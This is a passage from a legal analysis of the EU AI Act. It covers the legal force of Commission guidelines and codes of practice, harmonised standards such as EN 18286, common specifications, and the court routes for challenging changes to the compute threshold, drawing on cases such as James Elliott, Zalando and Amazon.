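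Under these tests, the 2025 guidelines are probably not binding. They state that they have no binding force, leave authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice and describe their main thresholds as indicative. The Act also expressly requires the Commission to issue guidelines.

The context is less favourable to the Commission. It has announced that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, and it alone enforces the duties of model providers. The bodies that received the banking guidelines could refuse to follow them. A model provider can also refuse, but it then faces a regulator that has already announced its view and can fine it.

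Guidelines also restrict the Commission, although they do not bind companies or the courts. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (C-189/02 P and others, 2005), a competition case, the Court held that an institution that publishes rules for its own conduct risks breaching equal treatment or legitimate expectations if it departs from them. A company that modified a model with a fifth of the original compute could rely on this ruling to challenge a fine, unless its case was exceptional enough to justify different treatment.

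Most of the document therefore adds no binding rule. It interprets words such as "training" and "provider", which the Commission has to do before it can enforce the Act. The presumption for modified models, however, assigns a legal consequence to a fact that the Act does not mention. The Commission could not enforce that presumption without first showing that the model has high-impact capabilities. As with benchmark scores, Article 51(3) probably does not allow the Commission to add a second presumption.

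The guidelines' rules for counting compute are easier to defend than the general counting method that the General Court objected to in the Meta and TikTok fee judgments. That method was set outside the delegated act that the law required, whereas the AI Act does not require a delegated act for counting compute. Adopting a measurement method by delegated act under Article 53(5) would still be safer.

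The code has even less legal effect, because private experts write it and companies choose whether to sign it. The Commission's adequacy assessment is the part of the process most likely to have legal effects, because a negative assessment allows the Commission to impose common rules.

In November 2025 the European Commission listed a dozen further items of guidance it was preparing, on subjects from reporting serious incidents to the duties of companies along the supply chain. For high-risk systems, Article 99 requires member states to take the Commission's guidelines into account when they set penalties, which gives those guidelines some legal weight beyond the duty in *Grimaldi*.

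### Palumbo's argument against open-ended duties

Codes and guidelines exist largely because the Act's wording is so general. Palumbo objects that this vagueness leaves political choices to the companies and the Commission. Palumbo calls them "systemic risk managers" because together they decide what values such as public security mean and how to balance them against other interests.

On Palumbo's reading of the case law, only the legislature may do three things that systemic-risk management seems to involve:

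1. **Use wide discretion over central parts of a policy.** The Act does not define "society as a whole", so whoever applies the phrase has to decide what it covers.
2. **Settle controversial problems.** People disagree about how much a model should be restricted for the sake of public security, and no technical test can resolve that disagreement.
3. **Make major decisions about constitutional values.** Reducing a risk may mean limiting what people can ask or publish, so somebody must decide when a public interest justifies restricting a right.

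In the longer version of the argument, these duties differ from older risk regulation, such as banking and product-safety rules, which also makes companies manage risks but mostly to protect things that are easier to define or measure. Palumbo adds that the July 2025 guidelines cover the scope and procedure of the duties, but not what systemic risks are or how to assess them.

The code covers this, but in a way that partly supports Palumbo. Outside experts chose the four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess, and each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The legislature did ask for codes to identify systemic risks, and the Commission can reject a company's criteria. Still, no elected body has decided how likely a model must be to help someone build a biological weapon before its provider has to withhold it.

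### A narrower reading of the duties

One reply is to read the duties more narrowly, as the law scholar Martin Husovec does for the parallel duties in the Digital Services Act in *The Digital Services Act's Red Line* (2024). On this reading, the Commission can require platforms to reduce risks through measures that do not depend on a post's viewpoint, such as design changes or better tools for users. It cannot use the risk duties to ban lawful content, because only a legislature can decide what people may not say.

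Applied to the AI Act, this would allow the Commission to demand better testing, stronger security for model weights or faster incident reports. The Commission could not order a provider to make its model refuse questions about immigration policy, for example, on the basis that the answers might harm society. The most political choices would then stay with the legislature, and Palumbo's third ground would be much weaker.

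EU courts prefer interpretations that keep a law valid, which favours this reading, but no court has confirmed it for either Act. It also works better for speech than for physical dangers. Deciding how much risk of a serious cyberattack is acceptable requires balancing safety against the benefits of a technology, even though it does not involve viewpoints.

The second reply comes from *Poland v Parliament and Council* (C-401/19, 2022). An EU copyright directive makes platforms liable for users' uploads unless they make "best efforts" to keep out protected works that rightsholders have identified. Poland argued that this forced platforms to filter uploads and so violated freedom of expression. The Court upheld the duty, while accepting that it restricted this freedom. It held that a law may use terms open enough to adapt to different situations and keep up with change, and that the legislature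 may let companies choose the measures that suit them best.

The judgment helps the AI Act, whose duties must also fit very different models and a fast-moving technology. It answers much of Palumbo's first ground, since open wording is evidently not unlawful in itself. But the case was about when a law may restrict fundamental rights, not about Article 290 or *Meroni*. The Court also relied on specific safeguards in the directive, including a rule that platforms' measures must not block lawful uploads. Article 55 of the AI Act has no equivalent rule for what models may generate.

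A court is therefore unlikely to strike down the systemic-risk duties as a whole, because they are much more specific than a blank instruction to protect society. The legislature required providers to test their models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect against theft, and it linked those risks to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

The Commission's individual decisions are more open to challenge. Palumbo's argument would hardly apply if the Commission ordered better security because tests showed that a model's weights were easy to steal. It would be much stronger if the Commission restricted a model because of its effect on "society as a whole" and had no more specific basis in the Act, even if the code recommended the same restriction.

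## Harmonised standards and common specifications

Private bodies also write the technical standards that support the AI Act. Codes of practice are a temporary substitute until those standards exist, but they lack the standards' main legal advantage, the presumption of conformity. Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standardisation, sets out how a privately written standard gains that presumption.

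### From a request to a presumption

EN 18286 is the first standard written to support the Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers of high-risk AI, which includes written procedures for design, testing, data handling and incident reporting. CEN and CENELEC are the two European standards bodies that took on the work, and their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries.

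The Commission lists the standards it wants in a yearly work programme, then sends the standards bodies a formal request. It made the AI request in May 2023, before the Act was final, and later revised it to match the adopted text. The request covered ten subjects, from risk management to cybersecurity.

JTC 21, a joint committee of the two bodies, wrote the draft. CEN's *prEN 18286* records that the draft went out on 30 October 2025 for enquiry, the stage at which national bodies comment and vote. A final vote closed on 11 June 2026. Digital Policy Alert dates the standard's adoption to 12 July and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October. The whole process took about 41 months.

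Public authorities have more influence at the beginning and end of this process than in the middle:

| Stage | Who can refuse or object |
|---|---|
| Request | National governments can block it under the examination procedure, and the standards bodies can decline it |
| Drafting | Nobody outside the standards bodies has a veto, though the Commission and national authorities can comment |
| Enquiry and final vote | National standards bodies, which are mostly private associations |
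| Assessment | The Commission can refuse to cite the standard, or cite only part of it |
| Before or after citation | Any member state or the Parliament can make a formal objection, on which the Commission decides |

The European Commission says it reviews the substance of each standard and cites only those that accurately reflect the AI Act. A formal objection can lead the Commission to restrict or withdraw a citation, but the presumption of conformity still applies while the objection is pending.

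Under Article 40, a system that follows a cited standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. An authority that disagrees has to show which of those requirements the system fails to meet.

EN 18286, the first AI standard, was written to support Article 17, but read literally, Article 40(1) gives it no presumption of conformity with that article. That paragraph mentions only the requirements for high-risk systems in Section 2 of Chapter III and the duties of model providers, and Article 17 is in Section 3. The Omnibus did not correct this, but it added a sentence to Article 40(2) that refers to a "presumption of conformity" with Sections 2 and 3 together. A court would probably follow the legislature's evident assumption that the presumption covers both sections, but the wording leaves some doubt for providers relying on EN 18286.

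### A private text that is part of EU law

The Court of Justice explained the legal status of harmonised standards in *James Elliott* (C-613/14, 2016). James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Dublin on crushed rock from Irish Asphalt. The rock contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the building cracked. The contract dispute depended partly on whether the rock met an Irish standard that reproduced a harmonised European one. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the standard.

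The Court first had to decide whether it could interpret a text written by a private body. It held that a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal "forms part of EU law", because the standard implemented a directive and determined whether a product enjoyed the presumption, and because the Commission had "initiated, managed and monitored" its preparation. Without citation, the standard would not have had that legal effect.

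The standard nevertheless remained voluntary. The parties could use other evidence to show whether the rock complied with it, and the presumption did not bind the Irish courts when they decided whether the rock was of merchantable quality under the contract. Because of the ruling, a national judge who is unsure what the AI standard EN 18286 requires can ask the Court of Justice.

If standards are part of the law, people have a strong claim to read them. Public.Resource.Org, an American nonprofit that publishes legal materials, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the General Court upheld the refusal. In March 2024 the Court of Justice set that judgment aside (C-588/21 P). It found an overriding public interest in disclosure because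 people need to be able to check what the law requires of a product. The European Commission (2024) acknowledged this finding when it next updated its list of medical-device standards.

The judgment concerned requests to the Commission for documents. It did not abolish copyright in standards or oblige anyone to put them online, and the national bodies still sell their editions. DIN (2026), the German standards body, charges at least €149.80 for EN 18286. An AI developer can easily afford that, but the price may well deter a rejected job applicant who wants to know what the developer of a CV-sorting system had to check.

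### Cigarettes and the choice of test method

A law can also make a private standard compulsory, for example by naming it as the only way to measure something. In *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (C-160/20, 2022), a Dutch foundation against youth smoking challenged the EU's method for measuring cigarette emissions. The Tobacco Products Directive limits each cigarette's emissions to 10 milligrams of tar, 1 of nicotine and 10 of carbon monoxide, and requires laboratories to measure them with methods from ISO, the private international standards organisation.

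Under the ISO method, a machine takes a 35-millilitre puff once a minute and leaves open the ventilation holes in the filter, which smokers tend to cover with their fingers and lips. The foundation preferred a method with the holes blocked and a 55-millilitre puff every 30 seconds, which draws about three times as much per minute. Many cigarettes that pass the ISO test would fail the foundation's, so the private method affects how strict the limit is in practice.

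The Court upheld the directive's reference to ISO standards. The legislature may refer to the technical standards of a body like ISO, and here it had set the limits and selected the measurement methods itself. The case therefore differs from *Dyson*, where the Commission's test departed from what the legislature had chosen. The directive also empowered the Commission to adapt the measurement methods by delegated act.

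However, the EU had not published the ISO standards in the Official Journal. The Court held that they could bind companies that had access to the official text through national standards bodies, but not the general public, including the foundation. The Dutch court therefore had to check, on the basis of a high level of health protection, whether the method actually used was suitable for measuring what cigarettes emit when smoked as intended.

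Applied to AI, the judgment supports a law that sets what to measure and the permitted limit, and leaves the measuring procedure to a published standard. It gives much less support to a law that also leaves the limit to the standard. The case was not about delegation under *Meroni*, so it does not show how far the legislature could delegate.

### Fixed and moving references

A law can refer to one version of a standard, such as "EN 18286:2026" (a static reference), or to whatever version is current (a dynamic reference). The legislature or the Commission knows exactly what it is approving when it uses a static reference, but with a dynamic reference it also approves future versions that have not yet been written.

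The Commission cites harmonised standards by dated version. If CEN publishes a new edition of EN 18286 in 2029, that edition will give no presumption of conformity until the Commission has assessed and cited it. A dated standard can still contain a moving reference if it requires the latest edition of another document, so the Commission's assessors need to check for these. The tobacco directive names the ISO methods without a date, and the Court did not decide in its 2022 judgment whether future editions would apply automatically.

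Suppose a standard for evaluating AI models contains 200 cybersecurity tasks, and an EU rule places extra duties on any model that solves at least 60% of them. One model solves 130 tasks, or 65%. Two years later, the standards committee replaces the easiest tasks with harder ones, and the same model now solves 90, or 45%.

If the rule refers to the first version, the duties attached to the model apply until an EU institution changes the reference. If it refers to the current version, those duties end on the day the new edition takes effect, although the model is no less dangerous than before. The committee would then have changed who is regulated, even if it only wanted a better test.

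With a fixed reference, almost every new model might pass the 60% mark within those two years, and the test would no longer single out the most capable. The safer solution is still a fixed reference, but one that the Commission can update quickly. Article 51(3) already allows it to do so by delegated act for the classification of systemic-risk models. A moving reference in that act would escape scrutiny, just as an automatic formula for the compute threshold would.

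### Is standardisation a delegation?

The *Meroni* conditions apply only if the EU has delegated a power. Defenders of the current system say it has not, because nobody has to follow a harmonised standard, providers can show compliance in another way, and the standard's legal effect comes from the Commission's citation. Ulrich Karpenstein and Roya Sangi defended this view in a 2020 legal opinion for the German economics ministry, arguing that *James Elliott* had not changed the voluntary nature of standards. Harm Schepel's *The Constitution of Private Governance* (2005) provides a broader defence. Schepel argues that standards bodies draw their legitimacy largely from their own procedures, such as openness and consensus, so it is misleading to treat them as borrowing public power.

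Manuel Campos Sánchez-Bordona, the Advocate General in *James Elliott*, took a middle position. He described the system as legislative delegation to a private body, "controlled" through the Commission's supervision. The Court did not adopt that description, and its judgment does not resolve the *Meroni* question.

Critics reply that standards are formally voluntary but largely binding in practice. Rob van Gestel and Hans-Wolfgang Micklitz made this criticism of European standardisation in general in 2013. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius applied it to the draft AI Act in 2021, writing that standardisation was "arguably where the real rule-making" would occur. Martin Ebers objected the same year that the draft left too many fundamental decisions to private bodies without democratic control.

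The AI Act puts pressure on companies to follow harmonised standards. OECD's *Making digital regulation work* (2025) describes the Act's high-risk requirements as deliberately abstract, with standards making them more prescriptive. A company that ignores the standards has to decide for itself what counts as an "appropriate" level of accuracy and then persuade an authority. For biometric systems, the pressure is legal as well as practical. Under Article 43, a provider that fully applies the relevant standards or common specifications may assess its own system, but one that does not must submit it to a notified body.

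The critics' second argument is that some standards involve value judgments. Suppose a standard for recruitment software accepts a system if it selects women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. A system that shortlists 50% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants would pass. Measurement cannot establish that this gap is acceptable, and EU equality law contains no general 80% rule. Micklitz argued in a 2023 study for European consumer organisations that standards bodies should not settle questions of this kind. ANEC, one of those organisations, similarly wants standards to follow political decisions and the Commission to keep final responsibility for compliance with fundamental rights, according to CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*.

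Defenders of harmonised standards have the better argument about the system as a whole. The scrap-metal bodies in *Meroni* calculated charges that companies had to pay, whereas EN 18286 has no effect under the AI Act without a Commission decision, and providers can depart from it. The Court of Justice gave the Commission's control as a reason for treating standards as EU law, so it would be unlikely to find that control missing a few years later.

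But that conclusion depends on the Commission assessing the substance of each standard. It relies partly on outside consultants for this, and ANEC wants a permanent team inside the Commission to replace them. If the Commission cited the recruitment standard after checking only its format and references, the committee would in effect have chosen the 80% figure. The challenge would then be strong, even though the system is lawful in general. The Commission could avoid it by refusing to cite that clause, or by requesting a standard that specifies how to measure the gap and leaves the law to determine how large a gap is acceptable.

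Process standards such as EN 18286 carry less of this risk, because they mostly specify what a company should document and who is responsible. The standards on risk management, data and accuracy will be harder to write without value judgements.

### When the Commission can write the specifications

Article 41 lets the Commission adopt common specifications, its own substitute for a harmonised standard, by implementing act. It must first have requested a standard, and one of four things must have gone wrong:

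- No standards body accepted the request.
- The standards did not arrive by the deadline.
- The standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights.
- The standards do not comply with the request.

In addition, the Official Journal must contain no reference to a standard covering the same requirements, and none must be expected within a reasonable period. The Commission therefore cannot act on a missed deadline alone, and has to wait if a late draft is about to pass its final vote. It also has to consult the Act's advisory forum, which includes industry and civil society, and tell the standardisation committee why it thinks the conditions are met.

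Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards but put more pressure on companies, because a provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. They raise no *Meroni* problem, since the Commission adopts them and national governments vote on them under the examination procedure, but they must still stay within the limits of an implementing act. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the overlapping specifications.

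In the recruitment example, the third condition would let the Commission act if the standards bodies insisted on a clause that protected applicants too weakly. It could refuse to cite the standard and write its own text. The choice of an acceptable gap would still be political, but the question would change from whether a private body may make that choice to whether the Commission may, which Articles 290 and 291 govern.

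*Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), recommends that the Commission use this power only in well-defined exceptional cases and with clearer safeguards for transparency and participation. That is sensible because a Commission draft does not automatically go through the public enquiry that a standard does.

### Late standards and the high-risk dates

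The standards were due in 2025, but in April of that year CEN-CENELEC told Euronews that the work would run into 2026. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs an AI standards consortium, said one reason was that the Commission had asked for standards in areas with no existing state of the art. JTC 21 was also unusually large, and its hundreds of experts needed to reach consensus.

To speed up their work, CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 in October 2025 to set up a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026 (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The decision was controversial, and Smith reported heated debates about working methods and participation rules. Acceleration weakens the legal case for giving this work to private bodies, because broad participation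 is one of the main arguments for trusting them with it. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has also examined the process after a complainant questioned its transparency and the range of experts involved.

By early December 2026, EN 18286 appeared to be the only AI Act standard that the Commission had cited in the Official Journal. It took almost a year to go from enquiry to citation. At the same pace, a draft that entered enquiry in early December 2026 would be cited in late November 2027, days before the requirements for Annex III systems begin to apply.

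The high-risk rules would already apply if the standards had been ready on time. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would have tied the start of these rules to a Commission decision confirming that standards or other support were available. The rules would have started six months after that decision for Annex III uses and twelve months after it for regulated products, but no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

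The Parliament and the Council turned those latest possible dates into fixed ones. This gave companies more certainty and removed a constitutional weakness. Under the Commission's version, the date on which people gained legal protection would have depended partly on how fast a private committee worked and on whether the Commission judged the committee's work good enough. The disadvantage of fixed dates is that the rules will begin even if some standards are missing.

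The Omnibus also now requires the Commission to request standards from the standards bodies that help companies comply with the AI Act and product-safety laws together, so that the maker of an AI-based medical device, for example, does not have to repeat similar tests and paperwork.

### The proposal to replace Regulation 1025/2012

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the Commission expects the regulation to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four. EN 18286 took 41 months, which is fast by that measure, and this suggests that the system suits AI poorly.

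The proposal would set clearer deadlines for requested standards and specify when the Commission can fall back on common specifications. It would also let the Commission use technical specifications from outside the official system more, and let other standards organisations contribute where the need is urgent or highly specialised. In response to *Public.Resource.Org*, it would create repositories that give free access to standards developed under EU law.

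Another change would allow "interim deliverables" to support conformity while the full standard is still being prepared. This could help AI companies considerably, but it would also give a text legal weight before the process that justifies trusting it has finished. The Commission would therefore have to assess such a text more thoroughly than it does a completed standard. Specifications from outside organisations raise a related problem, because those organisations may lack the national delegations and public enquiries that defenders of the present system rely on.

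Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026), a commentary for the open-source group OpenForum Europe, welcomes the proposal and lists uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards among the reasons for it. On 3 December 2026, SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), written with two other business groups, supported the proposal's aims but called for stronger representation of small firms. The Parliament and the Council have yet to agree on the text, so Regulation 1025/2012 still governs the AI standards now in preparation.

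## Who can challenge an update in court, and what judges review

EU law presumes that acts of the EU institutions are lawful until an EU court annuls them or declares them invalid. If the Commission changed the compute threshold in a way that Article 290 TFEU does not allow, providers would still have to follow the new threshold until someone with the right to sue won a case against it. Member states, the Parliament, the Council and the Commission have that right automatically. Companies and civil-society groups have to show that the act affects them closely enough.

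### Four routes to the EU courts

| Route | Who can use it | Deadline | Result if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annulment (Article 263 TFEU) | Member states and the main institutions; others only if they have standing | Two months, plus short extensions | The act is void for everyone |
| Failure to act (Article 265) | Member states and institutions; others only for an act that would concern them closely | Two months for the institution to respond to a formal request, then two months to sue | The institution has to act |
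| Plea of illegality (Article 277) | Any party to a case already before the EU courts | None of its own | The court disregards the unlawful rule in that case |
| Reference from a national court (Article 267) | Any national court; the parties can only ask for one | None, but national time limits apply | A ruling on validity that other courts follow too |

A claimant has two months to seek annulment, starting when the institution notifies them of the act or publishes it in the Official Journal. The courts' rules add ten days, and another fourteen for published acts. A provider that received a designation on 1 March 2027 would have until 11 May to sue. If the Commission published a delegated act the same day, the deadline for challenging it would be 25 May. The claimant must show that the institution lacked the power to act, broke an essential procedural rule, infringed the treaties or another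 rule of EU law, or misused its powers.

A company has standing in three situations:

- **It is the addressee of the act.** This covers a provider that receives a designation.
- **The act concerns it directly and individually.** Direct concern means that the act itself changes the company's legal position and leaves no real choice to whoever applies it. Individual concern is much harder to show. In *Plaumann* (Case 25/62, 1963), an importer of clementines failed because any other trader could also have imported them.
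- **The act is a "regulatory act" that concerns it directly and entails no implementing measures.** The Lisbon Treaty added this option in 2009. It covers delegated acts but not legislation, so it does not help a company that wants to attack the AI Act's original articles.

An action for failure to act works best where the law sets a deadline. In *Sweden v Commission* (T-521/14, 2015), the General Court ruled against the Commission for missing a 2013 deadline for delegated acts on chemicals that disrupt hormones. The AI Act sets a deadline of 2 August 2027 for the first acts under Article 2(13). But it requires updates to the compute threshold only "when necessary", which gives the Commission much more room to explain why it has not acted.

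Amazon used a plea of illegality to contest its designation under the Digital Services Act (DSA). In *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union explains that the challenged rule must be the basis of the contested decision or have a direct legal connection with it. Amazon could therefore challenge the article containing the threshold of 45 million users, because its designation would be invalid if that article were unlawful. A provider designated under the AI Act could use the same reasoning to challenge Article 51 or a delegated act that had changed it.

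National courts cannot declare an EU act invalid. A court that seriously doubts an act's validity must refer the question to the Court of Justice. A court of last instance must also refer the question if the answer is necessary for its judgment and not already clear. This route suits high-risk systems, which national authorities mostly supervise. For example, a company fined over CV-sorting software could argue in a national court that the Commission had unlawfully added that use to Annex III. The route suits general-purpose models less well because the Commission enforces the rules on them, and companies challenge its decisions in the EU courts.

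Waiting for one of these indirect routes can be risky. In *TWD* (C-188/92, 1994), the Court of Justice held that a company cannot contest an act through a national court if it could without doubt have sought the act's annulment but let the deadline pass. The EU courts apply similar reasoning to pleas of illegality.

### How judges review technical assessments

EU judges decide for themselves what a law means and whether the Commission had the power to act. They are more cautious with complex technical assessments, where they look for a manifest error and check whether the evidence is accurate and capable of supporting the conclusion. The titanium dioxide case shows how difficult it can be to review an assessment this way without redoing the science.

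Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paints, medicines and toys. In 2016 a French agency proposed that the EU classify it as a carcinogen when inhaled. *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes what followed. The European Chemicals Agency's risk assessment committee supported a milder classification. In 2019 the Commission adopted a delegated regulation classifying the substance as a suspected carcinogen if at least 1% of the powder consisted of particles no wider than 10 micrometres.

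The classification relied heavily on a study in which rats that inhaled titanium dioxide powder developed lung tumours. The results were useful only if the powder had not overloaded the rats' lungs. The committee calculated the load using the density of individual particles, but the particles clump together, and the clumps take up more space. Manufacturers, importers, users and suppliers sued, and in 2022 the General Court annulled the classification, partly because the committee had used the wrong density.

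France and the Commission appealed. Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta recommended overturning the annulment in February 2025, according to the legal commentary site Mondaq. The Court of Justice agreed with her that the General Court had gone too far in reviewing the choice of density, which required a scientific assessment. But it upheld the annulment in August 2025 (C-71/23 P and C-82/23 P) because the committee had not considered how clumping might affect the calculation, and so had not taken all the relevant factors into account.

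The distinction is useful, but judges still have to assess some of the science. To criticise the committee for ignoring clumping, they had to accept that clumping mattered. In practice, a regulator is in a much stronger position if it discusses an inconvenient fact and explains why it discounted it than if it leaves the fact out.

Suppose the Commission lowered the compute threshold because models trained with less compute had begun to match the best ones on a set of tests. Some of those models might have scored well only because they used much more computation while answering. A court should not work out a better threshold itself, but it could annul the delegated act if the Commission had never considered whether the extra computation explained the scores.

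Judges have more freedom when they review fines. Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Court of Justice of the European Union cancel, reduce or increase a fine that the Commission has imposed on a model provider.

### Zalando and the burden of counting

No EU judgment deals with a threshold for AI models, but the DSA is a close comparison. Palumbo treats the systemic-risk rules of the DSA and the AI Act as a single regulatory model, in which a threshold separates ordinary risks from systemic ones and the Commission supervises the companies above it.

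Zalando's website sells the company's own products alongside those of other sellers. Only the part with outside sellers counts as an online platform, because there Zalando hosts information that other businesses provide. The Commission counted more than 83 million monthly users, while Zalando estimated that only about 30 million counted as users of that part, which would have put it below the threshold of 45 million.

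According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025), Zalando could not tell which of its users had seen information from outside sellers. The General Court held that the Commission could therefore treat all of them as having seen it. Zalando had based its own estimate on the value of sales, but A&L Goodbody explains that people count under the law if they see the information, even if they buy nothing.

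A similar problem could arise with training compute. A company might use 1.2 × 10^25 operations on a model and say that 3 × 10^24 of them went on safety tests, which the Commission's guidelines exclude. Without separate records for the tests, the company would have trouble showing that its model was below 10^25. Under the reasoning in *Zalando*, the Commission could probably count all 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

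The court also rejected Zalando's complaint about the missing counting method, because legal certainty does not require a rule to remove all doubt. It thought some of Zalando's examples of inconsistent counting showed other companies breaking the rules, not a defect in the law.

### Amazon's attack on the threshold itself

Amazon accepted that it had more than 45 million users but argued that the threshold violated fundamental rights, including the freedom to conduct a business. The General Court agreed that the extra duties interfered with that freedom, because they could be costly and technically difficult. But the legislature has broad discretion over measures that involve political, economic and social choices, so a court will strike one down only if it is "manifestly inappropriate" for its purpose.

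Amazon argued that online shops pose no systemic risks because, unlike banks, they do not form an interconnected system. The court replied that the DSA covers risks to society as a whole that could affect a large part of the population. The court found it enough that a large marketplace could spread illegal content or sell dangerous products to many people.

Amazon also proposed less restrictive options, such as judging each platform by its social and economic effects. The Commission had considered this approach when it drafted the DSA and rejected it as slower, more expensive and less certain. The court accepted those reasons and added that even if a milder option existed, that alone would not make the threshold unlawful.

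This makes a direct challenge to the AI Act's compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations unattractive. Amazon suggested, among other things, a presumption that companies could rebut, and the AI Act already has one. A provider could correctly argue that compute is a weaker measure of capability than user numbers are of reach, but the chance to rebut the presumption is a good answer to that argument.

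The Amazon judgment gives less protection to a threshold that the Commission has changed. Amazon challenged a number chosen by the legislature, and its arguments were about fundamental rights, not delegation. If the Commission changed a threshold by delegated act, the court would also have to decide whether the new number was within the limits of Article 51(3) of the AI Act. The Commission gets no special deference on that legal question.

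Neither DSA judgment is final. Zalando appealed on 13 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*. Its six grounds include the claim that the General Court reversed the burden of proof, according to MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026). Tar (2026), in *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*, reported Amazon's appeal on 2 February 2026. The Commission has cross-appealed in that case. Peers's summary of the litigation, updated on 18 October 2026, describes Zalando's appeal (C-724/25 P) as still pending and lists Amazon's (C-40/26 P) and the Commission's (C-47/26 P) without a ruling.

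### A provider caught by a lower threshold

Suppose the Commission lowered the threshold to 5 × 10^24 operations, and a company had trained a model with 7 × 10^24. The delegated act would be a regulatory act, and it would directly affect the company by creating a presumption against its model and a duty to notify the Commission.

The Commission might argue that the company should wait until the Commission accepts or rejects its arguments against classification, because that is the decision that matters. The company could reply that the duty to notify arises without any such decision. The company has the better argument, and the titanium dioxide case, in which companies obtained the annulment of a delegated regulation, gives it some support. Because of *TWD*, the company should sue within the deadline even if its standing is uncertain.

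To win, the company would need to show that the change was not necessary to reflect the state of the art, that the Commission had overlooked a relevant factor, or that the evidence could not support the new threshold. Showing that 7 × 10^24 would have been a more sensible threshold would not be enough.

### A provider contesting its designation

A provider has standing to challenge a designation addressed to it. It can contest the Commission's assessment of the model and, through a plea of illegality, the threshold or criteria on which the designation is based.

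How much a provider must prove depends partly on whether its model is above the threshold. If it is, the provider has to rebut a presumption. A pending case under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition-style law for the largest digital companies, suggests how demanding that can be. The DMA presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if it meets three numerical thresholds. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, argued that raising doubts about the presumption should be enough to make the Commission investigate further.

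Advocate General Andrea Biondi disagreed in an opinion of 15 October 2026 (C-627/24 P), which does not bind the Court. According to Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, Biondi would require a "high degree of plausibility", meaning compelling arguments with no easily identifiable weaknesses. A company would also have to submit all its evidence with its notification. If it met the standard, the Commission could not reject its arguments without a market investigation. Schrepel objects that this reverses the approach of ordinary competition law, where the authority has to prove its case.

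The AI Act is probably at least as strict, because the provider must "demonstrate" that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risks, and the Act has no equivalent of the market investigation. A provider should therefore include its best evidence in its notification. A provider whose model is below the threshold is in a better position, because no compute presumption applies and the Commission must establish that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

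A provider can also continue its case if the designation ends. The Commission dropped its designation of Stripchat while the site's owner, Technius, was contesting it. The General Court held that Technius still had an interest in suing (InfoEUROPA, *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión*, 2026), but dismissed the action on 14 October 2026. This matters for AI because a model may be obsolete before judges rule on it.

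### A civil-society group opposing a higher threshold

If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, a digital-rights group would almost certainly lack standing, because the change would reduce the protection it campaigns for without altering its own legal position. Even Paris, Brussels and Madrid failed on standing when they challenged the diesel rules. A special regulation lets environmental groups ask the Commission to review certain acts and then challenge its reply in court, but no similar right exists for AI.

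The group could try to intervene in an existing case. The consumer organisation BEUC (2025) supported the Commission against Amazon, and the free-speech group Article 19 did so against Technius. The law journal eucrim lists another non-profit, the European Information Society Institute, among the Commission's supporters against Zalando. But there must be a case to join, and few providers would sue over a change that relieved them of duties. If a government or the Parliament sued the Commission, the courts' statute would prevent private groups from joining.

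A national court offers a less certain route. The AI Act is on the list of EU laws that approved consumer organisations can enforce through collective actions, so such an organisation could sue a provider for neglecting the systemic-risk duties. If the provider relied on the new threshold, the organisation could argue that the threshold was invalid and ask the judge to refer the question to the Court of Justice. But the judge might dismiss the claim because the Commission has exclusive powers to enforce those duties. Peers notes that the case law has also not settled whether private parties can enforce the DSA against the largest platforms.

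The standing rules therefore make it easier to challenge stricter technical rules than looser ones. This is unfortunate, because loosening a rule can raise more serious questions under Article 290 when it removes protection the legislature intended.

### The Parliament

The Parliament could challenge the higher threshold without showing that it was affected. Its action would go straight to the Court of Justice, so there would be no appeal. The Parliament could sue even if it had not objected to the act beforehand, as the sea-border case established.

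Parliament also needs fewer votes to sue than the 361 required to block a delegated act. Under its rules, its President normally brings an action on the recommendation of the responsible committee, and if the full Parliament votes on whether to continue the action, a majority of those voting decides. A group of members too small to block the new threshold might therefore still get it before the Court.

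The Parliament's best argument would be that the Commission had raised the threshold to reduce costs for companies, not to reflect the state of the art. Internal papers and minutes of meetings with national experts could be important evidence. If the Commission instead refused to update the threshold, the Parliament could formally call on it to act. A clear refusal would usually end the claim for failure to act, and the Parliament would have to seek annulment of the refusal.

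### Duties while a case is pending

Challenging an act in court does not suspend it, and a ruling can take years. The Commission designated Zalando and Amazon in April 2023, and the General Court ruled on their cases in September and November 2025. The titanium dioxide litigation ended almost six years after the Commission adopted the classification. Providers would have to meet the extra duties while a case was pending unless a judge granted interim relief.

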